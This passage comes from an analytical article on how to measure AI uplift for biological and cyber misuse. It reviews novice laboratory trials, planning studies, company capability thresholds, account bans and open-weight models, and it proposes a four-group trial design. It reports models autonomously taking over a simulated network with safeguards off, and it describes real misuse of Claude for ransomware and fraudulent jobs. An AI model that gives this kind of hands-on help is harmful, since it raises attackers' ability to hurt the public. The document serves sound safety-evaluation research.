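According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had ordered several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at each person's last attempt and found that only 33 people had used the right materials, four of them with an unsuitable method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was 12 out of 29 (41 percent) instead of 12 out of 56 (21 percent).

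The 41 percent may be too high for novices in general. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the hands-on work, and some who chose wrongly would have failed anyway. But the models often gave incorrect advice in the chats, so a lack of hands-on skill cannot explain every failure.

The wrong advice doesn't seem to have left AI users much worse off than people who searched the web. In the AI group, 16 percent succeeded at the same task, compared with 18 percent of the internet-only group. The wrong advice may have cancelled out any benefit from using the AI elsewhere.

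Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but participants could succeed more often without learning more. A novice who gets the right list of materials from a better model will do better that afternoon, but may be no more able to write the list herself the following month.

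### "Real uplift" at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish the *real uplift* they looked for at Los Alamos from *knowledge-based uplift*, which is help with describing or planning the work. Earlier researchers had mostly asked people to write plans, but completing an experiment takes much more than a good plan.

"Real" uplift therefore means doing a task better rather than describing it better, whether or not the person still has the AI. Someone could show real uplift while using ChatGPT and lose all of it when the session ends, or show knowledge-based uplift in a closed-book exam a year later.

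On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished the three-day procedure, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least this large about one time in four.

Those who failed could try again, and one more person in each group then succeeded. This brought the totals to four out of five with ChatGPT and two out of five without, although Romero-Severson and colleagues give the total without ChatGPT as three. Before the second attempt, an expert briefly told participants how to get past the point where they were stuck. Their success could have come from this advice, from practice on the first attempt or, in the AI group, from ChatGPT, which that group had throughout.

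The researchers' observations are more useful than these totals. In early tryouts, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The version used in the trial did not have this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. Both problems are reasons why a model with extensive biology knowledge may do little to help someone working in a laboratory.

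The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported more striking results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a sensitive virus procedure with AI as with the internet alone. AISI also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an AI model, and that models were better than experts with doctorates at helping people work out why an experiment had failed.

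A ratio of almost five could mean a rise from 2 percent to 10 percent or from 15 percent to 75 percent, which would warrant very different levels of concern. The findings describe what people achieved with an AI available. The lasting effect of help with a failed experiment is especially hard to guess, because a novice might remember what caused the failure and avoid it next time, or might ask the AI again.

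### Biology tasks at a computer

Effects have been much larger on tasks that need no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. "In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes. The study came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models.

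Zhang and colleagues' main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure appears to be an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy was about 5 percent with only the internet and just over 17 percent with AI, so people with AI got about three and a half times as many answers right but still got more than four out of five wrong.

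Gains were larger on some tests. On a set of questions about practical virology, novices' average score rose from 5 percent to 28 percent, compared with 22 percent for experts without AI. On another set about human pathogens, it rose from 10 percent to 41 percent, compared with 31 percent for experts. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Also, just ten novices answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and each answered many of them.

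AI made no detectable difference on one task, where people with AI scored 53 percent and people without it scored 58 percent. Everyone had received the scientific paper that contained most of what they needed, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped mainly in finding that information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result deserves little weight. However, it fits a pattern from the education trials, in which AI looks less useful when the comparison group has good materials.

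A model working alone often outscored novices who were using one. On a molecular biology test, for example, the model scored 49 percent and the novices with AI scored 25 percent. A novice could therefore have raised their score on that test by copying the model's answers, without learning any molecular biology. About 80 percent of AI users reported getting direct answers to key questions, and their written responses often seemed to contain the model's text. Most also tried to check the model's output, which might have taught them something. We can't tell from the scores whether it did, because they could use the AI until they submitted their answers.

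One part of the study came close to an unassisted test. The ten novices who answered the written questions worked for two months and switched between AI and no AI from one task to the next, so they did many tasks alone after practising with a model. But because they all switched, there was no group that had never used AI to compare them with. Zhang and colleagues alternated the conditions to cancel out differences in ability, not to measure learning.

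The alternation could have hidden some of the AI's effect. If a novice learned something useful from the model on Monday and used it in a task without AI on Tuesday, her unassisted score would rise, and the gap between her assisted and unassisted scores would shrink. Researchers who want to measure only how much AI helps during a task have to prevent this carry-over, or at least estimate it, but it is the effect that researchers studying retained learning want to measure.

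### Written plans

The earliest controlled trials asked people to write plans for an attack. RAND's 2024 study gave 15 teams either internet access alone or internet access plus an AI model, and experts' ratings of how workable the plans were did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, point out that the models in the study dated from the summer of 2023. OpenAI's 2024 study tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Participants with access to the model scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

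AI companies have since made such trials part of their safety testing. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials, including Anthropic's, had as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 found enough uplift to contribute to stricter safeguards. In its 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported average scores of 0.64 for experts with AI and 0.37 for experts with only the internet, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the best plans had flaws. In all these studies, people in the AI group wrote their plans with the model available, and expert graders marked the plans.

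Plans make it harder to measure learning because a person can keep a plan after losing access to the AI. She can follow a good plan later without understanding how to write another, so a closed-book test would miss part of what the AI gave her. But a high mark for the plan doesn't show that she could adapt it if something went wrong.

Gupta and colleagues ran the largest planning study, for Amazon. They recruited 527 non-experts, most of whom had taken a relevant college course, and asked them to make plans for fictional scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which ones came from AI users.

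Participants belonged to one of three groups:

| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan without the model | Revised it with the model |
| Control only | Wrote a plan without the model | Did not take part |
| Treatment only | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one. They counted uplift as "material" only if at least one measure of quality rose in both comparisons, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale. Of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plans, only the radiological ones met this standard, and the biological ones showed the least uplift. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested.

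The comparison for plans written from scratch is straightforward, because different people did the same task on the same day with and without the model. The comparison for revised plans has the same weakness as Active Site's endpoint. The crossover group had an extra day as well as the model, so people could correct mistakes they had noticed overnight and use what they had learned from writing the first draft. A control group that came back to revise its plans without the model would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra work. Because material uplift required a gain in both comparisons, extra work alone could not have produced the radiological result.

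The crossover group worked alone first and then with the model. Participants who used the model on the first day were not asked to return and write a plan by themselves.

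## Which outcome matters for misuse risk?

The trials of AI and misuse measured what people could do with access to a model. Whether that is the right outcome to measure depends on the *threat model*, a description of who might cause harm, with what resources and by what steps. If an attacker can use an AI from start to finish, her assisted performance determines how dangerous she is, and what she would remember without it hardly matters. If she loses access partway through, the rest of the attack depends on what she has learned.

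The METR account acknowledges that the Active Site trial directly addressed only one threat model, a novice in a laboratory. Other attackers would benefit differently. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a lone attacker gains information and help with troubleshooting but is still limited by her expertise and manual skill. A group can pool its members' skills. A state gains proportionally less because it already has experts, though even a small improvement may matter more when those experts have good laboratories.

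This classification covers attackers' resources. To choose between assisted performance and retained learning, a researcher also needs to know how long attackers will have the AI and how much of the work they must do themselves.

### What the companies' thresholds imply

AI companies set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI uses "counterfactual" to mean compared with what novices could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

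This threshold most naturally refers to assisted performance, since people get assistance while they are using a model. "Enables" is looser, because it also covers someone who studied with the model for six months and then made a weapon without it. OpenAI's description of the whole category mentions "skill-building" alongside research and help with laboratory work, but neither threshold does. A company that tested only assisted performance would be following the more obvious reading, but it could overlook a model that teaches well.

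An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy used similar language. It set a threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the "development capabilities" of moderately resourced state programmes. A programme's capabilities include what its staff know, so this wording comes closer to retained learning, but it would also cover a programme that just used the model every day.

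| Threshold | Who does the work | Outcome the wording suggests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | A novice with the model's assistance | Mainly assisted performance |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert whom the model enables, or the model with laboratory equipment | Either outcome for the expert, neither for the model alone |
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Largely the model, which automates attacks or the search for weaknesses | Assisted performance |
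| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | The model, with at most a goal from a person | Neither |
| Anthropic, people with basic training (earlier version) | A person or group with the model's help | Mainly assisted performance |
| Anthropic, state programmes (added in 2025) | A state's own staff | Either |

The last column is an interpretation, since neither company says which outcome it means.

A developer can also treat a model as having reached a threshold without a trial that settles whether it has. OpenAI treated a version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

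Both companies have been revising their rules. Anthropic has replaced the policy quoted above, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a further update to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI no longer thinks its framework fits the systems it is building. Either company could settle the ambiguity in its rules by adding a clause that states whether a model counts as dangerous only if people can do harm while using it, or also if they can do harm afterwards.

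### When the model stays available

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and the developer can't take it back. Someone who has downloaded such an *open-weight* model may never have to work without it, so a test of her unassisted performance would measure how well she does in a situation that is unlikely to arise.

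Specialised biology software is often open too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an assessment of 57 leading AI tools for biology, of which 82.5 percent had at least one open-source component. Of the tools the assessors considered potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open-source. These tools mostly predict or design biological molecules, so a novice may get little from them, but an expert who finds them useful can keep using them.

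Criminals have already used AI for work they apparently couldn't do themselves. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a person in Britain who used its model Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that this person could not have built or repaired the ransomware's main components without Claude. The same report describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities, though they seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English. The North Korean government had previously spent years training people for this work.

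If Anthropic is right, these people would have looked almost harmless on an unassisted test. The ransomware developer might have failed a closed-book exam on encryption and still had ransomware to sell. The North Korean workers had to hand in working code every week, and their employers' losses were the same whether or not the workers understood it.

The evidence of dependence is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic could see what people asked Claude to do but never saw them try to work alone. Someone who asks for simple code may be unable to write it, or may be saving time, as many professional programmers do. Anthropic could also describe only the people it caught, who may have been less skilled than those it missed. When Anthropic banned their accounts, they lost Claude as suddenly as the customer-support agents in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study lost their AI during outages,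 but nobody could measure what the banned users were able to do afterwards.

### When the model does the work

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, an AISI report from December 2026, describes a test in which people needed no skill. The two OpenAI models attacked a *cyber range*, a simulated company network used to test attackers, and took it over without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended.

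Suppose researchers gave a model like this to 50 novices and 50 security experts and asked both groups to attack that network. The two groups might do equally well, because the model would carry out nearly all of the attack. Nobody has run such a trial, but if this guess is right, neither the novices' starting skill nor anything they learned would matter, though people would still decide whether to attack and whom. Testing the model alone, as AISI did, would also be simpler than recruiting 100 people.

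Testing the model alone can overstate the danger if users lower its performance. In Zhang and colleagues' study of biology tasks, models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. Users can make the result worse when they have to relay questions and answers, or when they overrule good advice. The user's effect matters less when the model can act directly on a computer.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes much the same situation as the AISI test. A model meets it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack given only a goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to meet this threshold. The later GPT-6.2 Astra is also Critical for cybersecurity but only High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes'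 *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI therefore expects biological harm to need more human work, or at least more human expertise, than cyber harm.

Human skill may still matter in attacks on the best-defended computer systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the model on 226 problems in attacking real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's own tests, the model did break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. An expert working with the model might have got further on Irregular's hardest problems, and for attacks like those it would be useful to know what the expert had learned.

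For easier kinds of misuse, skill seems to matter less and less. ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported* (2026) reports that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and that one person can now create attacks that were impossible a year earlier.

Laboratory work has changed less, but it is moving in the same direction. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a robotic system in which AI models wrote the instructions, checked for mistakes and kept cells growing about as well as people did by hand. In another experiment, a robot assembled DNA by following a model's instructions. Someone with such equipment would need less practice at the bench. Few individuals have it, and no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested.

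### When access ends

A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off some or all of a user's access. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI says that when its monitoring finds an account that may be dangerous, it can watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity help, or suspend or ban it. A person may therefore lose help with the task that matters for misuse but still have a general assistant.

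OpenAI's safeguards for biology rely on attackers needing help over a long period. The company assumes that someone trying to make a known pathogen "would likely need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps", and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to interrupt that help. It also expects meaningful help with cyberattacks to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model.

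These are partly assumptions about learning, although OpenAI doesn't present them that way. Suppose two people ask a model for help whenever an experiment fails. One forgets each answer once the problem is fixed and needs the model as much in the sixth month as in the first. The other remembers what went wrong and needs less help each month. A ban in the sixth month would stop the first person but might only slow the second. How well a ban works therefore depends partly on how much people can do after the help stops, which the misuse trials didn't measure.

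The METR account proposes running large trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. If a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards. The account warns that this plan fails for releases that no one can roll back.

The same reasoning applies to learning, although the METR account doesn't extend it that far. Suppose a company releases a model in January and tightens its safeguards in July. People can then do less with the model, but they keep what they have already learned from it. Even a small amount of retained learning may therefore deserve attention if it concerns a very dangerous skill and many people have had time to acquire it.

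Learning is not permanent either, since people forget what they don't use. But a company can't control how fast they forget, and a determined person can practise. Saved answers and finished code also remain usable after a ban, even if the user learned nothing from them. The ransomware developer's customers could presumably keep using the software after Anthropic closed the account used to make it.

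The people who lose access may also have been skilled to begin with. In September 2026, CBS News reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Scientists who are banned lose Claude's help but keep their years of training and anything they learned from using it.

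Past cases give some reason to worry about trained people. Members with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The FBI concluded that a senior American biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. A trained person may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge, so a small lasting gain could matter more to them than a large temporary gain would to a novice.

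Trained people may also retain more. After three months of using AI, the senior patent lawyers in Autor and colleagues' trial were better at working without it. But reviewing patents is very different from laboratory work, and no misuse trial has tested whether trained people retain more.

### Does laboratory work need practised skill?

An attacker in an ordinary laboratory has to do the work by hand, even if she always has access to an AI. If that work can only be learned through practice, her assisted performance will depend on what she has already learned. Experts disagree about how much of the work an AI could explain in words.

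Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the spread of weapons, thinks that explanations are often not enough. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she found that many of the past state and terrorist programmes she examined struggled because they lacked tacit knowledge or organised their staff badly. When the Soviet Union moved production of one biological weapon to a new plant, the new plant received written procedures from the old one, but it still needed people who had worked at the old plant and years of further effort.

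Michael Kenney made a similar argument about terrorists and online manuals in *Beyond the Internet* (2010). He distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down, from the practical know-how they gain by doing something repeatedly in real conditions. He argued that a manual can provide technical knowledge but not know-how, so a terrorist who has only read about an attack is likely to bungle it.

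Both wrote before people could ask a chatbot what had gone wrong. A manual is the same for every reader, while an AI can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest a cause. Past failures with written instructions are therefore weaker evidence about AI than about books and websites.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They point to people without formal training who completed difficult technical work, including the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for his 2011 attack, and to scientists who have described complex laboratory procedures in writing. They then identified what someone would need to succeed, and judged that three models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through producing a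 live virus.

One of the three models, Llama 3.1 405B, is open-weight, so nobody can withdraw it. But Brent and McKelvey judged what the models wrote without observing a novice try to follow it. Their main example also involves chemistry rather than biology, and one man's success tells us little about how many others tried and failed.

SecureBio and other researchers created the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems that virologists usually learn to solve at the bench. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the leading model scored 43.8 percent, while virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. If a model trained largely on text can answer these questions, people have put more of this know-how into words than Kenney's distinction suggests. But being able to answer questions about a failed experiment doesn't guarantee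 being able to carry it out successfully.

Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of the DNA task in the Active Site trial can support either side, because more than half of the people who had the right materials and a suitable method still failed. Some may have lacked practice, while others may have followed bad advice at a later step.

The two sides are partly answering different questions: whether someone can describe a skill in words, and whether a person who has read the description can perform the skill without practice. A good cookery book can describe every step of making puff pastry, but most people's first attempt will still be poor. Brent and McKelvey's evidence mostly concerns the first question. The Active Site trial bears on the second, since people without AI usually needed several attempts even to measure small volumes of liquid. Practice seems to matter even when written instructions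 and videos are easy to find. It is less clear how much of that practice a better adviser could save.

The answer affects which outcome to measure, although neither side draws this conclusion. If clear advice is enough for a novice to succeed on an early attempt, assisted performance captures most of the danger. If novices need weeks of practice, those who succeed will have acquired a skill, and it may be too late to take away the AI.

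### When the AI is wrong

The user's own knowledge also matters because AIs make mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from an AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the Active Site trial, the models often gave wrong advice about materials, and someone who already understood the method would have had a better chance of noticing.

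Shen and Tamkin's results on debugging suggest that relying on an AI might make its mistakes harder to notice later. If the same happens in a laboratory, a novice could score well with assistance while the model's advice was right, then be unable to recover from one bad answer. No study has followed people long enough to see whether this happens.

The need to catch a model's mistakes is a weaker reason to measure learning than it was in 2025, because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes in the Active Site chats. Once a model is right more often than its user, someone who knows a little may do worse than a complete novice, by rejecting correct advice that the novice would follow. But biological work has many steps, and a single mistake can ruin weeks of effort, so the ability to catch rare errors could still decide whether someone succeeds.

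### When people teach others

Someone who has learned a skill can teach it to others, whereas someone who depends entirely on an AI can share its output or recommend it but can't train anyone to work without it. This difference matters little among people who can all use the same model, but it matters more if the others have no access or if people learn the skill best by watching.

Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests that tacit knowledge spreads mainly between people who work side by side, as it did when staff from the old Soviet plant helped the new one. A group might therefore need only one member who had learned a technique from an AI. The misuse trials mostly test people individually and count how many succeed. If a model produced one excellent learner and left nine people no better off, the average gain would look small, but the ten together might be as capable as a group of ten learners.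 This is an inference that nobody has tested in an uplift study.

The ransomware case shows that a person can also spread harm without teaching anyone a skill. The developer's customers learned nothing about encryption and didn't need to. Because anyone can copy software, distributing a product may matter more there than teaching a skill. Laboratory techniques are harder to package as a product, so teaching probably matters more in biology.

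### Is it reassuring if AI users learn less?

In some education trials, people who used an AI learned less than people who did not, which might seem reassuring about misuse. If would-be attackers are like those AI users, using an AI might leave them less capable in the long run than studying without one, and they would have wasted their time if a company later withdrew the AI.

It is uncertain whether attackers would learn less with an AI, because other trials found that AI users kept small gains. Even if attackers did learn less, this would reduce misuse risk only if someone could take the AI away and the attackers would have kept studying if they had never had it.

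No one can take away a downloaded open-weight model. A ban from a closed model ends access to only one product, and several companies offer capable models. A ban also has to come before the harm to prevent it. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. If this person had later lost access to Claude and forgotten how to carry out such attacks, the harm already done to those organisations would have been the same.

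The comparison with someone who studies alone is a less obvious problem. The Turkish students without AI kept working because they were in class and had grades to earn. A person who wants to cause harm has no class schedule to keep her working, so without an AI she might give up after a week of failed experiments and learn almost nothing more.

Suppose 100 people without AI and 100 people with it set out to learn a dangerous skill. The figures are invented:

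| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who start | 100 | 100 |
| People who keep going | 20 | 60 |
| Share of those who become able to work alone | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 |
| People who become able to work alone | 10 | 20 |

Among the people who keep going, those with AI are less likely to master the skill, as in the Turkish trial. But the AI group still ends up with twice as many people who can work alone, because so many more of them keep going. AI would reduce that number in this example only if fewer than one in six of the people who kept going with AI succeeded.

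Nobody knows whether AI makes would-be attackers more persistent, and the existing trials offer only hints. The Middlebury students enjoyed their work slightly more when they had AI, which might help people keep going. Liu and colleagues, though, found that people who had just lost access to AI were more likely to skip problems in two of their three experiments. If attackers reacted similarly, banning them from AI might discourage them as well as deprive them of help. But those participants had nothing to gain by trying harder, while an attacker presumably has a strong motive. The Active Site trial can't answer this question because its participants were attending a scheduled programme with a laboratory and staff.

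The reassuring argument is weakest for a lone person with a downloaded model, who can keep the AI indefinitely and might never have started without it. It is stronger for the North Korean workers. Their government had trained people for years before Claude was available, and without AI it would probably have kept training workers to become competent programmers. Those who relied on Claude instead may have learned much less. Closing their accounts may therefore have disrupted them more than Anthropic could have disrupted their better-trained predecessors, unless they found another model to do the work.

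## How could one trial measure both outcomes?

Researchers can measure both outcomes in one trial by randomly assigning participants twice, first to practise with or without the AI and later to take the test with or without it. Both outcomes matter for misuse because some attackers are dangerous for what they can do with an AI, and others for what they could still do after losing it. Nobody has published a misuse trial with this design, but researchers at a Chinese hospital have used it to study how novices learn to read lung scans.

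### Two groups and one extra test

The easiest way to improve an ordinary uplift study is to keep its two groups and test everyone once more without the AI. Wu and colleagues ended their logic-puzzle experiment with such a test, and the exam in the Turkish trial served the same purpose.

Suppose researchers try this with a harmless laboratory task (all figures are invented). With the AI, 45 percent of the AI group succeed, compared with 20 percent of the internet-only group. Two weeks later, when neither group has the AI, 15 percent of the AI group succeed, compared with 20 percent of the internet-only group. The AI has raised assisted performance by 25 percentage points and lowered later unassisted performance by 5 percentage points.

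But the researchers still wouldn't know why the AI group did so well at first. The AI might help anyone who uses it on the day of the test, or only people who have spent weeks getting used to it. To find out, they would need a third group that practised without the AI and then took the test with it. If 45 percent of that group succeeded, practising with the AI would have added nothing to what people could do with it, and an attacker could train from textbooks and open an account on the last day. If only 20 percent succeeded, the AI would be useless to a newcomer, and a company could do a lot of good by blocking people early.

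The AI group's fall from 45 to 15 percent is also hard to interpret because the same people took the two tests at different times. They may have forgotten things in between, or learned something from the first test that helped them in the second.

### Using chance twice

The better design begins with a test that everyone takes without the AI. It measures what Fan calls K₀, a person's unassisted capability at the start. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends collecting this information before random assignment, because someone who has just heard that she won't get the AI may not try as hard. Researchers can use the scores to put similar proportions of strong and weak starters in each group. They can subtract the first score from the last to measure how much a person learned only if they have checked that the two sets of tasks are equally hard.

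Everyone should also learn to use the AI before the assignment. Otherwise, some people would use it for the first time during the final test, and their scores would partly reflect unfamiliarity with chatbots. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that training both groups also avoids side effects of the training. Most of the researchers interviewed for it thought people in safety tests should have some training or already know such tools. The four-hour course in the Active Site trial would work for this.

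Researchers then randomly assign people to practise with or without the AI, and give both groups the same tasks, time and materials. Fan wants researchers to record how people use the AI, use those records to measure how much of the work each person does, and compare any software's classification of the records with that of human readers. In one of Fan's pilots, a shortcut that classified work tasks by their verbs agreed only moderately with human readers (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the readers agreed well with each other (0.80).

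Researchers also have to keep AI away from the group meant to work without it. Hong and colleagues gave participants restricted laptops, blocked AI models on both the laptops and the network, and let people read discussion forums but not post questions. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to using AI occasionally. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data.

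On the day of the final test, the trial randomises participants a second time. Half of those who practised with the AI have it during the test and half don't, and the same goes for those who practised without it. Nobody should know the assignments beforehand, because a person who expects to have the AI has less reason to revise.

In the invented example, the four groups might do as follows:

| | Tested without AI | Tested with AI |
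|---|---|---|
| Practised without AI | 20% succeed | 40% succeed |
| Practised with AI | 15% succeed | 45% succeed |

Each effect is a difference between groups:

| Effect | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted uplift (AI at both stages, compared with neither) | 45 − 20 | +25 |
| Retained effect (AI in practice only, compared with neither) | 15 − 20 | −5 |
| Help at the test alone | 40 − 20 | +20 |
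| Interaction | (45 − 15) − (40 − 20) | +10 |

The *interaction* is the extra benefit that people get from the AI at the test because they practised with it. Having the AI adds 30 points for people who are used to it and 20 for people who aren't, so the interaction is 10. They may have learned to ask better questions, or to send the AI a photograph when something goes wrong. The parts add up to the whole:

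−5 + 20 + 10 = 25

Practising with the AI lowers success by 5 points when people are tested without it and raises success by 5 points when they are tested with it. The average effect across the two tests is zero, so reporting only the average would hide both effects.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale, since an effect that is larger in percentage points may not be larger as a ratio. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results. Trattner prefers percentage points.

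Trattner's September 2026 protocol for studying AI-assisted fact-checking has two similar random assignments and defines two quantities. The *epistemic transfer effect* is the difference in later unassisted performance between people who practised in different ways, like the −5 in the example. The *tool-removal cost* is how much better people who practised with the AI perform with it than without it, like the 30 points between 15 and 45. Trattner stresses that this cost is not a loss of skill, since a person may need the AI to reach 45 percent and still know more than when she started.

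The protocol randomizes the AI's availability only among people who practised with it, so it has no counterpart to the 40 percent group and can't estimate the interaction. It tests people straight after practice to measure how much removing the AI lowers their performance, and again later to measure the transfer effect. The immediate test complicates the later measurement because it gives people more practice, some of it with the AI. Trattner's remedy is to give the immediate test to a randomly chosen part of each group. The four-group design avoids this problem because each person takes only one version of the final test.

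### Four groups at a hospital

*Tool and Trainer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the four-group design with 336 medical trainees who were new to reading scans. After a one-hour lecture, the trainees attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases of suspected lung cancer. In half of the workshops, an AI had outlined the suspicious spot on each scan and estimated the chance that it was cancer. The trainees then judged 30 scans, with or without the same kind of help.

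| | Judged scans without AI | Judged scans with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% correct | 75.5% correct |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% correct | 81.3% correct |

The workshop with AI raised unassisted accuracy by 3.2 points, though the effect could be close to zero (the margin of error runs from 0.2 to 6.3 points). AI help with the scans alone raised accuracy by 7.7 points. Having AI help both times added a further 2.6 points (the interaction), for a total gain of 13.5. The interaction is even less certain than the workshop effect. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts its margin of error at about 3.3 points either way, so the trainees may not have become any better at using the AI.

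This trial is a good model for the design, but we can learn little from it about chatbots. The AI labelled scans but couldn't answer questions, and the trainees still had to study each scan and make the decision. In the workshop they watched an instructor go through labelled examples, which is very different from having an AI do their work. They also judged the scans soon after the workshop, so the 3.2 points measure unassisted performance, not retained learning.

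Even with help at both stages, the trainees did slightly worse than the AI would have done alone, which was 25 of the 30 scans classified correctly (83.3 percent). A trial of this kind should also report the AI's own score, so that readers can tell whether the person adds anything.

### If access might end

In the invented example, the AI raises success by 25 points for someone who keeps it and lowers it by 5 for someone who loses it before the test. Real users don't know which of these will happen to them. Suppose a person who practises with the AI will still have it when she needs it with probability *q*. Her expected chance of success, in percent, is:

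45q + 15(1 − q) = 15 + 30q

Someone who never has the AI succeeds 20 percent of the time, so the expected uplift is:

30q − 5 percentage points

The expected effect is −5 points at *q* = 0 (the retained effect), zero at *q* = 1/6, 10 points at *q* = 1/2, and 25 points at *q* = 1 (the assisted uplift). With these numbers, even a fairly unreliable AI leaves people more capable than no AI. The value of *q* has to come from the threat model, because a trial can't show how often real users will lose access.

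A different comparison gives a different answer. Suppose two people have the same chance, *q*, of having the AI at the end, but only one of them practises with it. The difference between them is:

(15 + 30q) − (20 + 20q) = 10q − 5

This is zero at q = 1/2. A person with a one-in-three chance of access at the end does 5 points better by practising with the AI than she would in a world without it, but nearly 2 points worse than if she had practised alone. The first formula suits a company deciding whether to release a model, while the second is more useful for deciding whether access to the model during learning matters.

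Both formulas rest on several assumptions:

- Losing access has nothing to do with skill. If a company's monitoring mostly catches careless people, those who keep the AI will be more capable than average, and the formula will understate the danger.
- Access ends cleanly between practice and the task. Someone who loses the AI halfway through may already have the part she most needed.
- A person who loses it doesn't give up or turn to another AI, unless people in the trial could do the same.
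- People practise as they would outside the trial. If they expect a ban, they may take better notes.
- The model at the end is as good as the model in the trial. A better one would raise the 45 percent.
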